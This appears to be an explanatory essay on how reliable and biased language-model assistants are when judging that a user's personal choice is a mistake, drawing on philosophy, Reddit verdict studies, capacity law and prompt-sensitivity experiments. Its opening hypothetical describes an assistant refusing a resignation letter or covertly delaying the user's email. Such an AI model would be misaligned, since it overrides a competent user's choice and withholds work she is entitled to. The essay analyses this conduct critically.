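# Reliability and bias of language models' judgments that a user's choice is mistaken

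## What an assistant does when it judges a choice to be a mistake

People ask assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, which run on large language models, for help with private decisions as well as code and emails. They ask whether to take a job, leave a partner or begin a treatment, and the answer usually includes some judgment of the choice. Researchers have begun to measure how reliable these judgments are, and their results bear on what an assistant may do based on them.

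Suppose a 46-year-old woman with a permanent job in local government tells an assistant that she will resign in June and move back to her home town to look after her father, who has Parkinson's disease. She asks for a resignation letter. If the assistant thinks she is making a mistake, it can still write the letter without comment. It can write the letter and add a comment, such as that some employers grant carers unpaid leave. It can warn her that she is making a mistake, and repeat the warning when she comes back for a second draft. It can refuse. Or it can do something other than what she asked, such as writing a request for a year's leave instead or, if it has access to her email, delaying the resignation message until after the weekend.

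An assistant's verdict is its judgment that a particular choice is, or is not, a mistake. The assistant discounts a user's choice, to a greater or lesser degree, when it gives her decision less weight because of that verdict. If she asks for a resignation letter, adding a fact doesn't discount her choice, since she can use the fact or ignore it. Pressing a warning discounts it a little, and writing a different letter from the one she asked for discounts it a great deal, especially if she doesn't notice the change. Refusal is harder to place because its effect depends on how much the user needs the help. She can write a resignation letter herself in ten minutes, so a refusal does her little harm, but it would do much more harm to someone who needed help with a form in a language he cannot read.

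Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. Holding back the email clearly fits that definition. A refusal comes close only when the assistant refuses for the woman's own good, and not when it refuses to protect someone else, as it does when asked to help with a fraud.

### Three kinds of mistake

Her choice could be a mistake because she holds a false belief. She might think that her employer never grants unpaid leave, when the staff handbook provides for a year of it. She could also have the facts right but choose a poor way to get what she wants. If she wants her father to stay in his own house as long as he can, and her salary would have paid for the night carer who makes that possible, resigning works against that goal. Finally, she could know the facts and have a plan that serves her aim, while the judge thinks the aim is wrong or that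 she gives it too much weight. This judge thinks a daughter should not give up twenty years of pension for her father's last five years.

Anyone can check a false belief against the handbook. It is harder to establish that she has chosen a poor means to her end, because the judge has to know what she wants and forecast how each course would turn out. Still, her own aim sets the standard, and events may eventually show who was right. No document or outcome can settle whether the end itself is wrong. Suppose she resigns, the money runs short, her father dies after four years, and she says she would do it again. A judge who ranks security above care for parents will still call her choice a mistake. Another, who thinks children owe their parents this care, will say she did right and that staying in her job would have been the mistake. These judges agree on every fact and differ only in their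 values, which is why verdicts on ends depend more than any others on who is judging.

An assistant's judgment about a user's goals often looks like a judgment about how she pursues them. "This could damage your long-term financial security" sounds like a comment on her means. It is probably true, and she probably knows it, but it makes her choice a mistake only if financial security matters enough to her to outweigh her other goals. She never said that it did, so the assistant is assuming it. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, describe questions like whether a career change is right as normative questions with no universally accepted ground truth, whose answers depend on incomplete information, changing circumstances and the user's own values. They also note, from earlier work, that language models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill in whatever the user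 left out.

### The Reason View

A developer who wants an assistant to defer less to mistaken choices needs a justification, and some theories of autonomy offer one. Reath (1998) contrasts two approaches in the encyclopedia entry *Autonomy, ethical*. On the first, any values are compatible with autonomy as long as the person accepts them on her own. On the second, an autonomous person must be able to revise her values against a standard independent of her, and values that are morally flawed or clearly bad for her indicate that she lacks autonomy. Someone who takes the second approach can argue that a sufficiently bad choice is not autonomous, so overriding it does not violate the person's autonomy.

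The philosopher Susan Wolf developed a related idea about responsibility, the condition under which a person deserves praise or blame. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, challenged theories that trace responsibility to a person's deepest self. On these theories, a person is responsible if her desires control what she does and her considered values control her desires. Wolf's counterexample, which Sider quotes at length in *Wolf on Freedom*, is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, adopts his values, and as an adult sends people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. On reflection, he wants to be this sort of person. He meets every requirement of the deep-self theories, yet Wolf thinks it dubious that he is responsible. She argues that he lacks sanity in a special sense, a "minimally sufficient ability cognitively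 and normatively to recognize and appreciate the world". She develops this definition from the M'Naghten rule, a legal test of whether a person knows what he is doing and whether he knows it is right or wrong.

Wolf (1990), in *Freedom Within Reason*, expanded the argument into what she calls the Reason View, which holds that a responsible agent is able to recognise what is true and good and to act on it. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, explains what Wolf means by "able": the person has the capacities, skills and knowledge the act needs, and nothing prevents her from using them. On Wolf's view, someone who does the right thing for the right reason deserves praise even if she could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she could have done right. Philosophers call the capacity at the centre of such accounts normative competence.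 R. Jay Wallace, whose theory Russell compares with Wolf's, divides it into the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour accordingly.

Wolf's view gives an assistant less license to withhold help than it may seem to. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) report in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* that she thinks Reason constrains values without fixing them completely, so more than one course of action can be right. The woman who resigns and a brother who keeps his job and visits on Sundays may both be choosing well. The view is also about praise and blame. Even if JoJo is not to blame for what he does, the reason to stop him is the harm to his prisoners, and nothing in his case shows that an assistant should withhold a letter from a woman who harms nobody. The example is also open to doubt. Wolf rests it on what people ordinarily think of someone like JoJo,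 but Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) argue in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* that experimental data on people's judgments of him do not seem to support her.

### From the theory to a particular person

Wolf observes at the start of *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* that lawyers, judges and parents mostly take the conditions of responsibility as known and ask whether a particular person meets them. An assistant that applied the Reason View would likewise have to find out whether the woman can recognise what is true and good. It cannot inspect that ability directly, so it would have to infer it from how often her beliefs and values are right. It can check her factual beliefs against the world, but it has to judge her ends by its own view of what matters. If it wrongly thinks that care for a parent matters less than a pension, it will count her accurate sense of what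 she owes her father as a failure to recognise what is good, and so misjudge her ability too. She would find this mistake hard to correct, because an assistant that already doubts her judgment can treat her protest as further evidence against it.

Wolf's examples make it easy to overlook that her test depends on the morality of whoever applies it, because her readers already agree about who is wrong in them. She suggests that people hold the slaveowners of the 1850s less than fully responsible, since their society strongly encouraged what they did. But a slaveowner of 1850 who applied the same test might well have concluded that the abolitionists could not appreciate the good. The Reason View could be true and still give bad results when he used it. *Commentary on "Sanity and Irresponsibility"* recounts a related objection from a critic named Wilson, who rejects the moral half of Wolf's criterion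 because it invokes a definite theory of right and wrong. He would ask instead whether the person displays practical rationality. That makes the test less dependent on the applier's morality, but JoJo then counts as sane, which Wolf would not want to accept.

Psychiatrists face a version of this problem when they assess whether a patient has the mental capacity to make a decision. The law gives them a starting point, since many Western jurisdictions presume that adults are capable of making their own medical decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. Howe imagines two identical patients whose psychiatrists hold different moral beliefs. If the psychiatrists let those beliefs influence their assessments, they may reach different findings. Howe advises psychiatrists to always try to keep their own moral values out. This advice is hard to apply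 when an assistant judges a user's goal, because that judgment depends almost entirely on values.

Even if an assistant correctly judges one choice to be a mistake, that does not show that the user lacks the ability to choose well. Wolf gives the example of Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers, though nothing stops her from grading them. Wolf contrasts her with Tony, who is much like JoJo and whose upbringing prevents him from doing what is right. Wallace makes a similar point with a professional athlete who drops a very catchable ball but still has the ability to catch. Concluding that a user cannot choose well takes a pattern of failures, or evidence of something that blocks their judgment, and an assistant may have only a single message to go on.

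As Russell notes, Wolf concedes that the ability to do otherwise is a matter of degree and that observers cannot always know whether an agent is responsible. Russell adds that some people who are competent and rational by any ordinary measure still do not respond to the moral reasons others give them. If he is right, a user who resigns despite the assistant's objection has given it very little evidence that she lacks competence.

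### Names for the errors

A false alarm occurs when the assistant calls a choice a mistake and it was not one, for example if it tells the woman not to resign and resigning was right. A miss occurs when the assistant fails to call a mistaken choice mistaken. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes an example close to the woman's case. An assistant tells someone who plans to quit a job tomorrow, with nothing arranged, that it "sounds like the right call". If quitting was a mistake, that reply is a miss. Anthropic objects to the reply either way, because the assistant has heard an incomplete account and sounds far too sure.

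The number of false alarms and misses a judge produces depends partly on the base rate, the share of reviewed choices that are mistakes. When mistakes are rare, even a careful judge may give most of its warnings to people who did not need them.

Noise is variation in verdicts on the same case that has no moral or factual reason. If someone puts the woman's message to an assistant ten times and gets "mistake" six times and "no mistake" four times, the difference is noise. Skew is a systematic lean towards one group's values. An assistant that answers "mistake" all ten times because it has absorbed the outlook of people who rank careers above care for parents is consistent but may be wrong every time. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer reduces noise but not skew, and a user who sees ten matching answers may wrongly treat each one as further confirmation.

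### How many people ask, and about what

Anthropic randomly sampled one million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier identified 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, as personal guidance, meaning that people asked what they themselves should do rather than for objective information or general opinions. Four subjects made up 76% of the guidance conversations: health and wellness (27%), professional life and career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Most of the rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics or spirituality.

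The 6% would not have included the woman's message, because she announced a decision and asked for a letter, while the classifier looked for people asking what to do. It therefore leaves out choices that users mention while asking for help with something else. If she had asked "Should I resign?", Anthropic would have filed the conversation under its most prominent topic, probably career, although the question is just as much about her father's health and what she owes him. A low count under "ethics" is therefore weak evidence that answers rarely depend on values.

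Anthropic's figures cover only Claude's users, who do not represent the population, and the classifier, itself a Claude model, may have misfiled some conversations. Transcripts also cannot show what people did afterwards. They do show that some users came to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, and for those users a refusal may leave nobody else to ask. (Anthropic used the same conversations to measure how often Claude agreed too readily.)

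Cheng and colleagues distinguish users who want the model to decide from those who want help deciding. They also count a broader category of requests, those that treat a model as an authority on a personal matter. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, these requests became more common between 2023 and 2026, and younger users made more of them. The 52 people who donated their chat histories tended to underestimate how often they made such requests, and several were unhappy when they saw the figures.

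Neither study measures how many of the choices were mistakes. The share of mistakes among the personal decisions people bring to assistants remains unknown, and estimating it would first require a standard for what counts as a mistake.

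## What a verdict can be checked against, and how well people do

Counting an assistant's false alarms and misses requires knowing which choices were mistakes. Possible standards are what a crowd thinks, what experts agree on, what the user says she values, how she feels about the choice later, and whether the assistant's verdicts are consistent. Most of these standards work for only some of the three kinds of mistake: acting on a false belief, choosing a poor means to an end, and pursuing the wrong end.

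### A crowd's verdict

Researchers who test models on everyday moral questions often use "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 of its posts and 11 million comments. Commenters tag their verdicts: YTA if the poster is at fault, NTA if not, ESH if everyone is at fault, NAH if nobody is, and INFO if they need to know more. Other readers vote the comments up or down. After 18 hours a bot labels the post with the tag of the highest-scoring comment, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). The official verdict therefore comes from a single popular comment and doesn't show how many people disagreed.

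Many researchers count the tags instead, but in different ways. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, grouped YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH, and took the side with more comments as the verdict. Yudkin and colleagues called a post controversial when between a third and two thirds of the weighted comments condemned the poster. If 45% of commenters blame someone, she is not at fault under the first method, but her post is controversial under the second. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) covers 7,500 posts with at least 50 comments each. About 64% of the 1,260,818 tagged comments cleared the poster, so a model that always answered "not at fault" would agree with that share of them.

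A crowd's verdict is worth more when its members judge independently. Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 adults to judge two AITA dilemmas each, showed some of them how the forum had split, and then asked everyone again. Among people who learned nothing about other views, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning the person switched sides or became less sure. The figure was 15.9% among people who saw only the percentage split, without any arguments, and 27.3% among those in that group who held the minority view.

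Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, found the reverse of conformity in over 6,000 threads on the forum. Commenters did not shift toward the official verdict after it appeared. This is somewhat reassuring, but the bot has already set the label by then, and the people who shaped it could read one another's comments as they wrote.

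AITA's users are also an unusual group. Yudkin and colleagues note that 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29, and *SocialGaze* (2024) warns that the forum's norms may be those of young, English-speaking North Americans. Unequal verdicts can have causes other than prejudice. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* found that the forum blamed self-described men more often than women. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) suggests that men may feel freer to post stories in which they behaved badly, so it compares men and women whose posts are otherwise similar. Anyone measuring skew in a model's verdicts also has to control for differences between the posts.

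AITA's greatest limit is that its posts are mostly about how one person treated another. In Yudkin and colleagues' data, 44% involve someone doing something that another person in the relationship disapproves of. If the woman who wants to resign and look after her father posted her story, commenters would probably tell her that she is not at fault, since she owes her employer only her notice. They could be right even if losing her salary makes it impossible to keep her father at home. They have only her account, so they can't check her beliefs, and they know little about whether her plan will work. Their verdict comes closest to being useful for judging ends, because it shows what one community thinks people owe each other. Chen and colleagues caution that neither popularity nor certainty shows that a moral judgment is correct.

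Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, found that seven models often disagreed with the AITA forum's verdicts. Those disagreements aren't necessarily errors, and agreement doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because a model may have been trained on the thread and its verdict. To reduce that risk, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, though models trained since then may have been trained on those too.

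### Agreement among experts

Expert agreement is a good standard where events have tested what the experts say. If ten pension advisers give the woman the same figure for what she would lose by leaving at 46, she should believe it. If the same ten also agree that she should stay in her job, their agreement can mislead her, because it may come from spending their working lives on pensions and so giving them a lot of weight. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) also cites research showing that professional advisers tend to steer clients towards the options they choose for themselves. Expert agreement is therefore a good standard for identifying false beliefs and a fairly good one for judging means, but on ends it may reflect only what a profession values.

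Clinicians who assess mental capacity have the job closest to the one some proposals would give an assistant, because their findings decide whether a patient's choice stands. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires them to assess whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. One of the Act's opening principles prohibits treating a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. A doctor who thinks a patient is foolish to refuse an operation may therefore look more closely at the patient's capacity, but can't find incapacity on that basis alone. The Act thus separates whether a choice is wise from whether the person is able to make it, as the Reason View also requires.

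Even on this narrower question, clinicians often disagree about who lacks capacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 consecutive patients on a hospital ward in Lausanne. Thirty-eight were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment, and a senior psychiatrist judged 14 more incapable of consenting. Experienced clinicians agreed with the psychiatrist on 57.1% of the patients judged incapable and 96.5% of those judged capable.

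Those percentages fit 8 of 14 patients and 138 of 143. On these counts, the clinicians missed six patients whom the psychiatrist found incapable, and the psychiatrist disagreed with five of their 13 findings of incapacity. They agreed with the psychiatrist on about 93% of the patients, but a clinician who declared all 157 capable without meeting them would have agreed on 91%. The study also treats the psychiatrist's opinion as the truth, though the psychiatrist may have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

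Clinicians agree more when they score the same structured interview. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* reports excellent agreement between raters who used such an interview. But agreement between raters doesn't show that a tool correctly identifies incapable patients. In Lausanne, a different questionnaire identified only 35.7% of the patients whom the psychiatrist judged incapable.

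Hospital figures also come from places where incapacity is common. It affected 26.7% of the patients in Lausanne, and *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* found at least some incapacity in 24.6% of 114 people with blood cancer. Incapacity is presumably far rarer among people asking about a career change. If clinicians judged these people with the same skill, a larger share of their findings of incapacity would be wrong.

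### What the user values, and how she feels later

The simplest way to find out what a choice is meant to achieve is to ask. If the woman says that keeping her father at home matters most, an assistant can test her plan against that aim. Her stated values are the natural standard for judging her plan. They also show which false beliefs matter, since an error about unpaid leave is serious only if she would have taken the leave. They can't show that her aims are mistaken, because this standard accepts whatever she says she wants.

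People do not always state their values fully or accurately. Suppose a man tells an assistant that his priority is paying off the mortgage, and a week later asks for help booking a six-week trip. The trip is a mistake by his stated values. But perhaps he was repeating what his wife wants, or has since learned that he is ill. An assistant that relies on his first statement may be holding him to a value he never had or no longer has.

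His feelings after the trip may be better evidence, since by then he has lived with the choice, but they also depend on luck. If the woman resigns and her father dies three weeks later, she may bitterly regret a decision that was sound given what she knew. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely may regret nothing. Luck should even out over many similar choices, so regret can show which kinds of plan tend to go badly. This makes it useful for judging people's choice of means and for identifying false beliefs that events expose.

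Regret is much weaker evidence about ends, because a choice can change the person who looks back on it. A man who joins a strict religious order may approve of his choice ten years later by standards the order taught him. If he had stayed out, he might have been just as glad of that. Regret is also hard to use in practice, because assistants rarely learn what their users went on to do.

Psychiatry offers some evidence on how people feel after others have overridden them. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* describes a British study in which most patients who regained capacity approved of their treatment in retrospect, even when it had gone against their wishes. This is probably the study by Owen and colleagues of 115 acute psychiatric inpatients that appears in *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*.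 The result supports the idea that people sometimes welcome interference later, but it doesn't transfer easily to an assistant and its users. The researchers heard only from patients who had recovered, and these patients had lacked capacity when others overrode them, while nothing suggests that the woman writing her resignation letter lacks it.

### Consistency between verdicts

The remaining standard is consistency, which can be checked without outside information. If an assistant tells the woman that resigning is a mistake, but tells a man with the same job, savings and family circumstances that he is right to resign, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, even if we don't know which.

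The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when someone changes a detail that should not matter, such as the user's sex. If the verdict flips in 20 of 100 cases, one of the two verdicts in each of those 20 cases must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts, or 10%, are errors. In general, the error rate is at least half the flip rate, provided that each case has a single right answer and the detail really is irrelevant.

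Consistency is the only standard that works for judgments about false beliefs, means and ends. Testing for it can prove that a judge makes errors but not that a verdict is right, since a judge with a strong bias can pass every test.

### How people judge one another's choices

Ambuehl and colleagues studied people with definite views about how others should choose. In a Cologne laboratory, 303 participants decided which options a later participant, the chooser, would have. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 today and €10 in six months; or €5 today and €1 in six months. Participants could remove options as long as they left at least one. They could also send the chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't need to remove an option to express an opinion. Their own pay didn't depend on what they removed.

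Participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 45% consistently required some minimum patience, while 38% never removed anything. When participants restricted the options, they said in 65% of cases that the chooser was better off as a result.

Among participants who removed options in Ambuehl and colleagues' study, those who were most patient with their own money let choosers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, on a scale that ran to €5. If participants had been protecting others from a weakness they recognised in themselves, the least patient should have set the strictest limits. The researchers call this pattern ideals-projective paternalism, meaning that people act as though others share their ideals, or ought to. Delaying every payment by a week, which removes the lure of immediate cash, did not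 make participants more lenient.

A further test separated disapproval of the chooser's goals from worry that he might make a mistake. The researchers replaced the present and future payments with two immediate ones, one in euros and one in a laboratory currency whose exchange rate only the chooser knew. The exchange rate determined which payment was better for him, so participants could no longer object to his goals. In this version, participants restricted the options and called the restriction helpful in 11.7% of rounds, compared with 26.0% in the main experiment. More than half of the well-meant restrictions in the main experiment therefore seem to have come from disapproval of the chooser's goals.

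Participants took some account of the chooser's own view. They were stricter with impatient choosers who said they often regretted their decisions than with those who said they were happy as they were. Some of the removed options are also hard to defend. Giving up €9 in total to have €5 today makes little sense unless the chooser badly needs the money now. The experiment has no standard that could show the restrictions were wrong about the choosers' goals.

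The study does show that the interventions rested on false beliefs about choosers. Participants expected others to choose much as they did themselves, an error called the false consensus effect. The more patient ones set stricter limits without realising that these would affect more people. In the most patient quarter of those who intervened, 29.5% underestimated how many choosers their limits would constrain, compared with 9.0% in the least patient quarter. On average, though, those who intervened overestimated how common the choices they wanted to prevent were. They thought their limits would constrain 9.5% of choosers, but the true figure was 5.6%.

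Participants who never removed an option held opinions similar to those of participants who did. When the researchers made everyone pick a single option for the chooser, patient people picked patient options whether or not they had earlier been willing to restrict anyone. The participants who never removed an option had therefore reached a verdict, but they did not discount the chooser's choice because of it.

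In an American experiment reported in *Free to fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited 14,000 participants to watch over others choosing between a safe payment and a risky one. Some of the choosers misunderstood the odds and wrongly favoured the risk, a mistake that participants could check. Over 85% of participants sent the correct information when they could, while only about a third removed the risky option when they could (Urban, 2025, *VoxEU Column on Paternalistic preferences*).

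In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) points out that the Americans could inform or restrict, but not both. In his experiments, interventions fell by more than 60% when choosers had full knowledge of a gamble, which again suggests that people interfere less when they have no false belief to worry about. Those who still interfered gave their own preference about as much weight as the chooser's, even when they knew what he wanted. They also leaned towards safety. When both the participant and the chooser preferred the safe payment, participants imposed it in 79.6% of cases, but when both preferred the gamble, they imposed it in only 52.2%.

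### Whether matching a human adviser is enough

Since people judge each other so unevenly, it might be enough for an assistant to match them. People already take advice from friends and professionals who are often wrong, and some of those who write to an assistant have nobody else to ask. This argument works well for false beliefs. If an assistant reads the staff handbook as accurately as a competent colleague would, the woman loses nothing by asking it. The argument is harder to apply to ends, because without an agreed standard we can't measure a human adviser's error rate and compare the assistant's with it. An assistant that only matched the people in Cologne would project its ideals onto users as they did.

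Claims that models already match people are often based on ratings. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 230 participants justifications for moral choices, written by people or by two models from OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 family. Participants agreed more with the models in hard personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five, though this preference was clear only for the newer model. They preferred the human answers on questions with no moral stakes. Garcia and colleagues also describe earlier studies by Aharoni and colleagues and by Dillion and colleagues, in which model responses scored higher than human ones on qualities such as intelligence and morality.

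None of these ratings measures accuracy. The footbridge dilemma has no known correct answer, so a reader who agrees with a justification may only share the values behind it. Garcia and colleagues' measure combined agreement with the reasoning and with the yes-or-no answer. The newer model approved of such sacrifices less often than the human writers did, so readers who also disapproved would have agreed with it more, regardless of how good its arguments were. Participants also agreed less overall with justifications they believed came from a machine, whether or not they were right about the source. These models are years out of date, so the results may not hold for current assistants, but agreement would not measure correctness even with better models. The woman would probably give high marks to an assistant that praised her decision, even if the decision was a mistake.

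Even an assistant that judged as accurately as a good friend would have no more right to intervene than the friend, who can tell the woman that she is making a mistake but can't hold back her letter. Clinicians can sometimes override a patient's choice, but the law requires more than a finding that the choice is unwise.

Human advisers also differ from one another in a way that copies of one assistant do not. If the woman consults three people who are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. Real advisers' errors are not fully independent, but her brother, her manager and her neighbour at least have different values and know different things about her. Asking one assistant three times does not improve accuracy in this way if its errors come from skew, and other people who ask it about leaving work to care for a parent will get answers skewed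 the same way.

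## How wording and question format change the verdict

The woman who wants to resign could write about herself or ask on behalf of "a friend". She might mention that her brother agrees with her, ask outright whether she is wrong, or only describe what has happened. If these versions contain the same reasons, an assistant should give them the same verdict.

### Rewriting the story

Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their 2,939 AITA posts in eleven ways. Three were surface edits that deleted a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Two were point-of-view edits. One stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?", and the other retold the story in neutral language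 about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive cue, such as the narrator's admission that she had reacted this way before.

Four models, all since replaced by newer ones, judged each original three times and each rewrite once, producing 129,156 judgments of rewrites. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. A flip is a verdict on a rewrite that differs from the majority verdict on the original. The table compares the flip rates with the share of posts on which the three verdicts on the original did not all agree.

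| Model | Three runs disagreed | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface flips as mostly ordinary run-to-run variation, since the 7.5% flip rate falls within the 4% to 13% range of disagreement between runs. That comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits. The run-to-run figure counts a post if any of three verdicts differs, while a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority. A single rerun would differ from that majority less often than the run-to-run figure suggests. Even using that higher figure, surface edits flipped nearly twice as many of GPT-4.1's verdicts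 as reruns did. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, probably do change a few verdicts. Some edits also removed details that were not trivial, such as the narrator's height and weight in a post about body image.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect than surface edits. The first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts and the third-person version 27.3%. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

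However, the narration may not be the whole cause, because the labels changed too. Models judged the original posts with the forum's own labels, such as YTA, and the retold versions with labels such as "At_Fault" and "Main_At_Fault". The experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the narration. The retelling could also have altered something relevant to the verdict. Two reviewers found that all 100 rewrites they checked kept the central conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of voice can make a person's intentions stand out less.

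Of the point-of-view flips, 55% changed whether the narrator was blamed. The rest changed the verdict in other ways, such as from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is". For a user who only wants to know whether she did wrong, the flip rate is therefore about 13%. Explanations were also more confident for the third-person versions, but only by about one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, per 1,200 words, which few readers would notice.

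### One sentence about a cup of tea

Persuasive cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts. The share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points when she reported that other people thought she was wrong. It also rose, by 1.9 points, when she insisted that she had done nothing wrong, although a sycophantic assistant would presumably have sided with her.

In one post, a man writes that his girlfriend often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and gently tried to talk her out of it. She was upset because she felt judged and thought she could no longer come to him if the tea made her anxious. He accepts that she is an adult who can make her own decisions, and he asks whether he was wrong to question this one. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

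Gemini then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 wrote that he had tried to influence her decision when he should have respected her autonomy. Across all rewrites of this post, 26 verdicts flipped, 24 of them from clearing him to blaming him.

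The man thought his girlfriend was making a mistake and pressured her a little, as an assistant does when it presses a warning on a user. Whether the models treated this as harmless or as paternalism depended on one sentence about how he felt afterwards. A reader might infer something about his character from his self-assurance, but he said the same thing to her about the tea in both versions.

### Changing the question

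How a developer presents a case to a model also affects the verdict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's standard format, a single message contained the instructions and the post, and the model gave a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation. They tried three alternatives on a smaller sample. The first asked for the explanation before the verdict. The second moved the instructions to the system message, the text a developer uses to set up an assistant before the user writes. The third gave the model only the story, without instructions, and another model sorted the free-form reply into the same verdict categories.

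On 100 unmodified posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%, though neither change added any facts. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models on reruns, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved. The paper's abstract reports 67.6% agreement between the structured formats, but its appendix reports averages of 71% to 78% for the same four models, and the paper does not explain the difference.

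Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that question format matters more than any change they made to the story, but their sampling makes this hard to establish. For the format tests, they chose equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, so posts on which GPT-4.1 blamed the other party made up a quarter of the sample. Across the full set of posts, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable, flipping only 8.9% of the time when the story changed. Verdicts in a sample with fewer of these posts would flip more often whatever the researchers changed.

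The most striking change came when models saw only the story, without the standard instructions. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% with the instructions. Many of the replies offered sympathy and practical advice, and the model that sorted the replies found no verdict in 21% of them. Its fine distinctions were unreliable. On a small sample, it agreed with one human reader 48% of the time and with another 56%, and it found "no verdict" about twice as often as they did. It was much better at telling whether a reply faulted the narrator at all. On that simpler question, removing the instructions moved 775 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing her and 100 the other way.

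This is a practical problem for anyone who wants an assistant to act on its verdicts. Users often just describe their situation. A developer might have the model answer a separate, hidden question, such as whether the user's choice is a mistake, yes or no. If these results carry over, the model would find fault far more often when answering that question than when writing the reply the user reads. The two formats differ in how much evidence the model needs before it says "mistake", but the experiment can't show which format is more accurate.

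Changing the labels on the options can change a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a small Llama 2 model from Meta almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent values reversed. They also found that the earlier study's data had made saving old people the first option about three times as often as saving young people, so a model that habitually answered "Case 1" seemed to value the old over the young.

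Oh and Demberg then balanced the data and tried 16 versions of the prompt. The most consistent model in this test, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.61% of cases. The standard is strict, since one different answer counts as failure, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The same model was much more consistent on some questions than on others. Its answers to three versions of the prompt did not all match in 16% of cases when the choice was between people and pets, and in 70% when it was between men and women. Random answers would give 75%. A model with no reason to save a man over a woman still has to choose, and letting the label decide does no moral harm.

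Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, worked out how to tell harmless tie-breaking from a real distortion. They asked models to choose between two paint colours for a child's room, or between two CVs, and then swapped the order. They began at temperature zero, a setting that removes almost all randomness from a model's output. A model that always picks the first option at this setting may be breaking a tie, or the order may be overriding a weak preference. If it values one colour at 5 and another at 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2, it will choose the colour it values less whenever that colour comes first, because 5.2 beats 5.1.

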